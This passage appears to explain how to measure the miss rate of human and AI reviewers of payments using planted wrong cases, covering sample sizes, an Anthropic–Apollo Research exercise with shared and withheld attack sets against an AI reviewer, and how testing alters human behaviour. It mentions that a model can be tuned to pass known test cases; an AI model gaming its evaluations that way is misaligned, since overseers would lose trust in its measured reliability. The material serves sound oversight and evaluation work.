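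A small test can't show that a reviewer rarely misses wrong payments. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted wrong payments, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 2% takes about 150 planted payments without a single miss. At one per working day, testing one person takes around seven months. A model can review 150 cases in an afternoon, but the firm should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

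The test cases also need replacing, because a company that knows them can tune a model to pass them. When Anthropic worked with the safety company Apollo Research, Apollo shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. In the withheld set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

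Planted payments may also change the human reviewers' behavior they are meant to measure. Planting one a day would raise the share of wrong requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 170, and people who expect tests may read more carefully. That would help while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate would then be a poor guide to how reviewers would perform once the tests stopped.
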